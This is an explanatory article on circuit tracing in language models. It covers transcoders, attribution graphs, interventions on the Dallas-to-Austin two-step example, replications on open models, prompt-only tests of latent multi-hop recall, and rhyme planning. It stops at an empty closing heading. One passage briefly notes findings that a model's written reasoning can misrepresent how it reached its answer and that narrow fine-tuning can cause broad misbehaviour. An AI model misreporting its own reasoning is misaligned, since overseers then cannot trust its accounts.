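# Circuit tracing in language models and its need for access to model internals

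## Explaining a model's behaviour from outside and from inside

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining one output of a language model in terms of the internal steps that led to it. A researcher builds a graph of those steps and tests it by changing some of the steps inside the model. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in this form in March 2025. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow.

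A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a score to every possible next piece of it. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model computes. As the model processes text, it also produces intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input. Most users see only the prompt they type and the model's answer. Circuit tracing requires both the weights and the activations, but most outsiders have access to neither for the strongest models.

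### Three questions about one output

Attributing an output to a cause means scoring how much that cause contributed. Suppose a model receives "The keys on the cabinet" and continues with "are". Someone who asks why may want to know which words of the prompt, which training texts, or which internal steps mattered. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these feature, data and component attribution. They argue that researchers answer all three questions with the same few techniques: perturbing the supposed cause and watching the output, computing a gradient (how fast the output changes with a small change in the cause), or fitting a simple linear model to the behaviour around one case.

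Tracing a model's behaviour to words in the prompt requires much less access than tracing it to the training data. Anyone who can send prompts can change "keys" to "key" and see the continuation become "is". Such results still need careful interpretation. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report that popular input-attribution methods disagree with one another, and that deleting words can produce unnatural inputs on which the model behaves oddly. The direct way to test the influence of a training document is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. This is infeasible at scale, especially if documents interact, because *n* documents form 2ⁿ possible subsets. Researchers therefore use gradient-based approximations, which require the training data and the weights.

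Neither kind of answer shows how the model gets from "keys" to "are". The model might carry the plural subject forward past "cabinet", or it might respond to a stock phrase. Two models can give the same answer to every prompt a tester tries and still compute it differently. Circuit tracing investigates these internal steps.

### How a transformer computes

The models discussed here are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector, or list of numbers, for each. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and is only the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have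 added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much a position draws on each earlier one. The head then adds a transformed copy of the information from those earlier positions to the residual stream at the current position. In the example, a head at "cabinet" could draw on "keys" and copy over the information that the subject is plural. A head computes where to draw information from separately from what to copy, so a researcher can study one while holding the other fixed.

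MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) process information at one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Leaving aside a rescaling step before each layer, and writing *x* for the residual stream at one position, a pair of layers does this:

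*x*_mid = *x* + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

*x*_next = *x*_mid + MLP(*x*_mid)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, which score each token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. A standard function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, so a researcher can calculate how much each head or MLP layer added directly to the score of "are" over "is". This is about the simplest form of component attribution. It misses a component's effects through later layers, which account for most of the difficulty in attribution.

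### Earlier ways of finding circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. The idea comes from image models, where Chris Olah and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that the connections between neurons reveal meaningful algorithms. Elhage and colleagues applied it to transformers in 2021, but only to models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, which they had found much harder to understand. For ordinary models, researchers came to rely on activation patching. For example, they run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and on "The key on the cabinet", copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how far the preference for "are" falls.

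Doing this for every connection is slow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) counted 32,491 connections between the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm (2023) automated the search by removing connections one after another, but it needed a great many runs. Neel Nanda's attribution patching, from the same year, replaced the runs with an estimate, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output measure. This scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is inaccurate where the gradient is flat, and Hanna and colleagues reduced that error by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known one and still fail to reproduce the behaviour when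 it runs without the rest of the model. Transcoder circuits, which followed in 2024, are also graphs of connections but use different components as nodes.

### Why neurons were hard to read

Whole attention heads and MLP layers do many unrelated jobs, so a graph of them is coarse. Neurons are smaller units, but a single neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it means that they cannot tell from one active neuron alone which of several unrelated things the model has detected.

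The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction among its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, with each feature absent from four inputs in five, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. This interference does little harm as long as few features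 are active together. High-dimensional spaces have room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, so the idea seemed plausible for real models too.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about trained language models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, and that rotating perfectly separate directions is enough to produce them. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from superposition.

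### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one might recover the list from many such vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies this reasoning and treats the task as sparse dictionary learning, a known mathematical problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network with one wide hidden layer. It takes an activation vector *h*, computes feature activations *z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the vector as *Dz* + *c*. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of activity in *z*, so that only a few features are active on each input. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

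*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports using an autoencoder to extract more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. People could interpret many of these features. It is harder to establish whether the model itself uses them, because an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct much of a model's state from the wrong features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder accounted for about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, while another type recovered nearly all of them.

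Even if the features were right, tracing would face another difficulty, because an autoencoder describes the network's state at one point but not how one state turns into the next. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP layer and another feature just after it. Patching on one sentence may show that the surname feature helped activate the later one, but not whether English surnames would have done the same or whether the surname feature would have this effect in other sentences. The path between the two features runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection depends on the input.

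A transcoder gets round this by imitating the layer. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP layer's input and learns to produce the MLP layer's output. Its training loss is

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how strongly training favours few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. Since the residual stream only adds things up, the direct contribution of feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer, at the same position, is

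(activation of *i*) × (decoder vector of *i* · encoder vector of *j*)

Feature *i*'s contribution to the input of feature *j* is *i*'s activation multiplied by a factor that depends only on the transcoders' weights, so the factor is the same for every prompt. If the factor is 0.5 and *i* has an activation of 4 on some prompt, *i* adds 2 to the input of *j*. A similar formula covers routes through attention heads if the attention pattern is treated as fixed. A researcher can find a circuit by working backwards from a feature and keeping only the largest contributions at each step.

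Dunefsky and colleagues picked a feature at random from a late layer of GPT-2 small and traced what fed into it without looking at any of the text. The trace led back to semicolons, surnames, years such as 1973 and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside bracketed academic citations, and the texts that activated it most matched this guess.

It is less clear whether transcoders are also better approximations. The three researchers judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. Their transcoders were at least as faithful as autoencoders at a given sparsity in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. Shi and colleagues cite contrary evidence from the release notes of Gemma Scope,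 a large open collection of autoencoders. Its developers found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The better argument for transcoders is that one can trace through them. But the fixed connection strengths belong to the transcoder, and they hold for the model only as far as the transcoder imitates it well.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of later MLP layers as well as their own. They arrange the features active on one prompt into an attribution graph. They add that simpler transcoders, or even raw neurons, can replace the cross-layer transcoders and still give useful insights.

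### Levels of access

A tester's methods depend on how much access the developer grants. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a review of circuit research by several laboratories, credit purely behavioural experiments with many of the field's main discoveries. These include in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, and the finding that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. They think behaviour leaves other questions open, such as whether a model really plans ahead or only produces text that looks planned.

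White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has it, but the company that owns a closed model has to grant it.

Some developers offer access that falls between seeing only a model's text and seeing its internals. Some return token probabilities along with the text, which lets testers detect smaller effects of changing a prompt. If a changed word lowers the probability of "are" from 0.95 to 0.60, the visible answer stays the same and only the probability shows the effect. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through an interface. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can then send prompts to the copy. This lets a tester learn how further training alters behaviour. One such effect is emergent misalignment, which Lindsey and colleagues also count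 among the behavioural discoveries. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, a model misbehaves in unrelated matters too.

Circuit tracing needs activations from a very large body of text to train the transcoders. Computing the graph for a prompt then requires the model's weights and its activations on that prompt, and checking the graph requires overwriting activations in the running model. Token probabilities and a fine-tuning interface don't give the tester any activations.

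## How circuit tracing works, shown on a question about Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. The model has to produce the answer as its next token, so it cannot write out the middle step. It might still go through Texas internally, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt as the introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies on Haiku, using the method that Ameisen and colleagues published on the same day.

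### Training the cross-layer transcoder

Before choosing a prompt, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features will replace the model's MLP layers. Each layer has its own set of features, which read the residual stream at that layer.

Let *x*_ℓ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer ℓ reads, and let *E*_ℓ be a matrix with one encoder vector per feature. The activations of that layer's features are

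*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*E*_ℓ *x*_ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves larger numbers as they are, so a faint match with an encoder vector does not activate the feature. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

*ŷ*_ℓ = *D*_1→ℓ *a*_1 + *D*_2→ℓ *a*_2 + … + *D*_ℓ→ℓ *a*_ℓ

The matrix *D*_k→ℓ holds the decoder vectors that layer *k*'s features use to write to layer ℓ. In a ten-layer model, a feature in the first layer has ten decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one. The reason for this design is that models often strengthen the same information layer after layer. One cross-layer feature can replace what would otherwise be a long chain of near-identical features in the graph.

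Training minimises the sum of two losses. With *y*_ℓ for the model's true MLP output, they are

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖*ŷ*_ℓ − *y*_ℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(*c* · ‖*d*_i‖ · *a*_i)

The second sum runs over the features *i* of each layer, *d*_i is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and *c* are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so an active feature adds to the loss, but a very strong activation adds hardly more than a fairly strong one. The formula includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, without making the activations sparser.

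Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of several sizes on Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. The largest had 30 million features for Haiku and 10 million for the research model. On an average token, 235 features were active in Haiku's transcoder and 88 in the research model's. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent for Haiku and 11.5 per cent for the research model, so the transcoder leaves a good part of Haiku's MLP computation unexplained. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute but only has to be done once, because the same transcoder can be used for every prompt.

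### Building a model that matches on one prompt

Researchers can use a trained transcoder to build a replacement model. It runs like the original, attention layers included, except that it replaces the output of each MLP layer. At each of these layers, it computes the activations of the layer's features, then sums the contributions from those features and the features of earlier layers to produce the new output.

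The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. With the 10-million-feature transcoder, its most likely next token matched that of the 18-layer model on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy tokens by choosing prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining any one answer, especially because small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

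They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the divisors in the normalisation steps (which rescale the residual stream before each layer), and the true output of every MLP layer at every token. The local model uses the recorded attention patterns and divisors instead of computing its own. At each layer and token, it also adds an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate. Its activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly.

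This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder has found the right features. A transcoder full of meaningless features would also match, but with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. The match also doesn't establish whether the local model and the original respond alike when something changes, which they call mechanistic faithfulness.

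The adjustments make the direct effect of one feature on another linear, meaning that doubling the first feature's activation doubles its contribution to the second. Take a "Dallas" feature at the word "Dallas" and a "Texas" feature in a later layer at the end of the prompt. In the original model, information travelling between them can pass through three kinds of nonlinear operation:

- An MLP layer bends its input through its neurons. In the local model the features have replaced the neurons, and a route that runs through another feature counts as two separate edges, so no direct route crosses an MLP.
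- An attention head computes its pattern from the residual stream, so a change at "Dallas" could change where the head looks. With the pattern fixed, a head that gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6 always adds 0.6 times a fixed matrix times the stream at "Dallas".
- Normalisation divides the stream by a number that depends on the whole stream. With that number fixed, it only multiplies by a constant.

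The remaining steps between the two features are addition and multiplication by constants. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold at each feature. Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show what information a head carried over from "Dallas" but not why the head attended to that word.

### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Input nodes represent the tokens of the prompt. Feature nodes represent the features active at each token, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. Error nodes represent the error terms and have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from an output stops when it reaches one. Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

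The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(s→t) = *a*_s × *w*(s→t)

Here *a*_s is the activation of the source, and *w*(s→t) is the summed weight of all direct paths from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the attention heads. In full,

*w*(s→t) = Σ_ℓ *d*_s,ℓ · *J*_ℓ *e*_t

where *d*_s,ℓ is the vector that *s* writes at layer ℓ, *e*_t is the encoder vector of *t*, and the matrix *J*_ℓ combines all the routes from layer ℓ at the source's token to the target's layer and token. The sum runs from the source's layer up to the layer just before the target's. Because some routes run through attention heads, *w* depends on the prompt's attention patterns.

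Researchers can compute a target's edges from every source with a single backward pass, holding the nonlinear parts constant, so they don't have to list the routes one by one. The computation needed to build a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. On long prompts, researchers can reduce this computation by starting at the output and expanding only the most influential nodes.

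An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a "say Austin" feature, which raises the score of the token "Austin", receives input from two features and an error node:

| Source | Activation | Path weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 67% |
| "say a capital" feature | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Error node | | | 0.4 | 13% |

The edges add up to 3.0, which is the feature's pre-activation, the number that goes into JumpReLU. If the threshold is 1.2, the feature is active at 3.0. Without the "Texas" feature, the sum would be 1.0, below the threshold, and "say Austin" would switch off. The shares describe how the input of 3.0 is made up, so removing a source that supplies 67 per cent of it doesn't necessarily lower the activation by 67 per cent.

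### Pruning the graph

Around a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Most of these edges barely affect the answer. Edge weights alone do not reliably show which features matter, because a feature with no direct edge to the output can still strongly affect it through other features.

The pruning procedure scores each node by its influence along all paths. It first takes the absolute value of every edge and divides each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix *A*. An entry of *A*² gives the combined strength of all two-step paths between a pair of nodes, *A*³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives

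*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The infinite sum causes no trouble because edges only run forwards through the model, so there are no paths beyond a certain length.

To continue the example, suppose the output "Austin" gets 70 per cent of its input from "say Austin" and 30 per cent directly from "Texas". The direct path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.30. The path through "say Austin" adds 0.70 × 0.67, or about 0.47, for a total of 0.77. The "say a capital" feature has an influence of 0.14 and the error node 0.09, so these two would be removed first. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses "Austin" would rank as high as one that promotes it equally strongly.

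By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary choices that keep graphs readable. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

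Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and prompt tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node. If an error node supplies 13 per cent of the input at each step of a three-step path, the completeness score is 0.87, but the replacement score is 0.87³, or about 0.66. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the unpruned graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

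The same scores also measure what pruning loses if deleted nodes are counted as errors. For a prompt in which the model completes an invented organisation's acronym, a loose pruning threshold kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87. The default threshold kept 55 nodes and gave 0.70, and a stricter one kept 27 and gave 0.58. A graph small enough to read quickly therefore omits much of what produced the answer.

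### Naming features and grouping them

The pruned graph is a network of numbered features, and people have to work out what each one represents. They look at the texts that activate a feature most, the tokens it promotes, and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words and are easy to label. Many features in late layers promote particular tokens and are also easy to label, for example as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take longer to label.

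Several features often do the same job on a given prompt, so researchers group them by hand into supernodes. Features in a group can differ in ways that don't matter for the prompt. For example, one of Haiku's "Texas" features is active on text about law and government in Texas. The Dallas question doesn't involve law, so Lindsey and colleagues put this feature with the other Texas features. An arrow between two supernodes is an average of the edges between their members, with more weight given to members that get most of their input from outside their own group.

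For the Dallas prompt, the simplified diagram has two branches that meet. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features and partly through direct connections to the output. This is the two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

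The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, with no "Texas" feature in between. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut alongside real two-step reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models often bypass the middle step through a learned link between the first and last items.

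Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, examined a public graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At the threshold they used, the graph had 1,182 features. The accompanying hand-made diagram uses 22 of them, in five groups, while their own automated procedure sorted 458 into eight groups. Both simplify the same graph, and someone has to decide which features to leave out. Lindsey and colleagues say that a practised researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours.

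### Changing the middle step

Everything so far describes the local replacement model. To test whether Haiku itself works this way, researchers alter a feature's activation, replace the feature's normal contribution inside Haiku with the altered one, and measure the effects.

Features that write to several layers complicate this. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. If a researcher adds the change at both while the model runs, the effect may count twice, because layer 3 already reacts to the change at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range should be after the change, and hold the outputs at those values. The MLP layers after the range respond normally, while attention patterns stay as they were in the unaltered run.

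Constrained patching guarantees part of the test's result. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. When a researcher suppresses A and the patched range extends to B's layer, B must fall by the amount the graph predicts, because both calculations use the same fixed weights. The test therefore provides evidence only through its effects on C and the token, which is why Lindsey and colleagues treat the change in the model's actual output as their most important evidence.

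The researchers fixed their labels and groups for the Dallas prompt before measuring any effects, then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued the sentence with something other than a capital. The two branches of the diagram therefore behave as separate parts of the computation.

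Suppressing "Dallas" removes the start of both the two-step route and the shortcut, so these results alone would not show whether the answer depends on Texas. A more direct test changes the middle step and leaves the prompt alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a matching graph with "California" features leading to "say Sacramento". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the shortcut to Austin was still available, but the changed middle step overrode it.

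Other replacements for Texas also worked, although places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger push. This kind of evidence is weaker because the push sets features to values the model would never produce by itself. Setting a feature to zero often does too little to change the answer, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need the stronger push because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. A successful swap shows that the "Texas" features can control the answer, but it does not measure how much of the original "Austin" came through them and how much through the shortcut.

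### Repeating the test on other models

Two months after the original papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for tracing open models. It computes the graphs, displays them in a browser and runs interventions. The library let Patel, Zhang and Hu test many questions like the Dallas one, instead of a single example, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026).

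Researchers wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. They traced each question on Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that write only to their own layer. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini then described the features and grouped them into supernodes. It found a group for the correct middle step on 97 questions. On two others, the graph contained features for the middle step but the procedure failed to group them. On the last, the pruned graph contained no such features.

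GPT-5 mini was given the question and Gemma's most likely answers when it grouped the features, so it could have inferred that "Texas" should appear and been biased toward finding it. The interventions are a check on this bias. When Patel and colleagues set the middle-step group to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell, and when they doubled its activation, the probability rose. This happened both on questions Gemma had answered correctly and on ones it had got wrong, so the middle step is evidently a regular part of how Gemma handles such questions.

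In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a third model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder. They built their graphs from the model's neurons and grouped the neurons automatically. When they steered a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" was 52.7 per cent, with "Oklahoma" second at 22.1 per cent and "Atlanta" third at 11.8. When they steered several groups with other labels in the same way, such as one for two-word capitals, "Austin" stayed at 96 or 97 per cent. The "Dallas Texas" group clearly matters, but "Austin" remained the most likely answer, possibly because other neurons also carry the information about Texas or because a shortcut also leads to "Austin".

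### How often the method works

A more general check compares the influence a graph assigns to each feature with the effect of removing that feature. Ameisen and colleagues did this for every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence a graph assigned to one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the second feature's activation when the first was removed. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the pairs of features in the same order.) Part of this agreement is probably automatic, because each patch covered three layers and effects within those layers largely follow from the fixed weights. Agreement is worse for effects many layers later.

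A feature's influence along all paths also predicted how much removing the feature would change the model's output. It was a better predictor than the feature's direct edge to the output, and a much better one than how active the feature was. This supports using influence for pruning, but it does not confirm any particular path in any graph.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough impression, based on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. Their published cases come from the successes, and even in those, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does. In some of the failures, error nodes prevent them from tracing the output back to the prompt. For example, when Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all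 the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The Dallas case shows that Haiku can go through a middle step, on a prompt where the method happened to work well. Each graph covers one run of the model. The review of circuit research by several laboratories, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, calls such graphs "execution traces". It points out that they can follow the steps from Dallas to Austin without directly showing how models store facts in general.

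### What prompts alone can show about two-step recall

Someone who can only send prompts, with no access to the model's internals, could ask which state contains Dallas, what the capital of Texas is, and then what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. If the model answers the first two questions correctly but fails the third, it has the facts but did not combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this the compositionality gap, a term from earlier work by Press and colleagues.

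A correct answer is harder to interpret. If the tester replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland" and the answer changes to "Sacramento", the model may have worked out the state first, or it may have memorised a capital for every large city. Lindsey and colleagues produced the same change in the answer by leaving "Dallas" in the prompt and swapping only the model's internal representation of the state. No edit to the prompt does quite that, because the prompt never mentions the state.

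Testers can instead choose questions for which a memorised link is unlikely. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask models questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They leave out any question whose first item and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The Dallas question would be unlikely to pass this filter, because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin.

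Another approach is to teach the model invented facts. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This success is strong evidence of two-step recall, because the first item and the answer never appeared together in the training data. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, the test requires a fine-tuning interface as well as prompts.

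In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) used only prompts to test a range of models. The questions linked largely unrelated facts that the models had already learned, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score under 5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored 60 per cent on two-step questions and 34 per cent on three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

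The Gemini result is slightly uncertain because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but a little hidden reasoning may have gone undetected. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to the reported 60 per cent and Opus 4's from 17 to 31. The added numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute.

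Claude 3.5 Haiku did very badly on Greenblatt's hard two-step questions, although Lindsey and colleagues had found that the same model combined two facts to answer an easy one. These findings are compatible because the link from Dallas to Texas is far more familiar than the age at which Tesla died, and familiarity makes a difference. Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 per cent when Greenblatt used better-known facts. Greenblatt's prompts are more informative than the trace about how reliable Haiku's two-step recall is, because the trace covers only one question.

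Prompts are less useful for finding out why a model fails, because different failures can produce the same wrong answer. The model may never have retrieved the middle step, or it may have retrieved it and not used it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites studies of model internals in which later layers often didn't use a middle step the model had retrieved. Patel and colleagues' interventions on Gemma fit this account, since strengthening the middle step raised the probability of the right answer even on questions the model had got wrong.

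## Planning a rhyme and naming an opposite in three languages

A tester can find out whether a model knows the middle step of the Dallas question by asking it which state contains Dallas. There is no equivalent question for a rhyming couplet. The second line has to make sense and end on the right sound, and a model that writes one token at a time could produce the same line in two ways. It could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that fits. Or it could plan, choosing the last word before starting the line and writing towards it.

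### Choosing "rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit" to the line break, a separate token between the two lines. Features on the word "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The "rabbit" features then promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the topic combining at the last word.

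To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature, which they had found in another poem. They made this change at one token at a time and measured the probability of each candidate last word. The change had an effect only at the line break, which is evidence against the idea that activating "green" strongly enough would work anywhere in the text.

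The planned last word affects the wording that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by tracing "like", a word from the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features appeared in its graph, where they promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku worded the line differently and ended it with another word, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

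The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, the first line ended in "light", and without an injection Haiku ended the second in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads up to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light".

The 70 per cent figure measures how reliably the features can control the ending, not how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they studied. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

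### What the finished lines reveal

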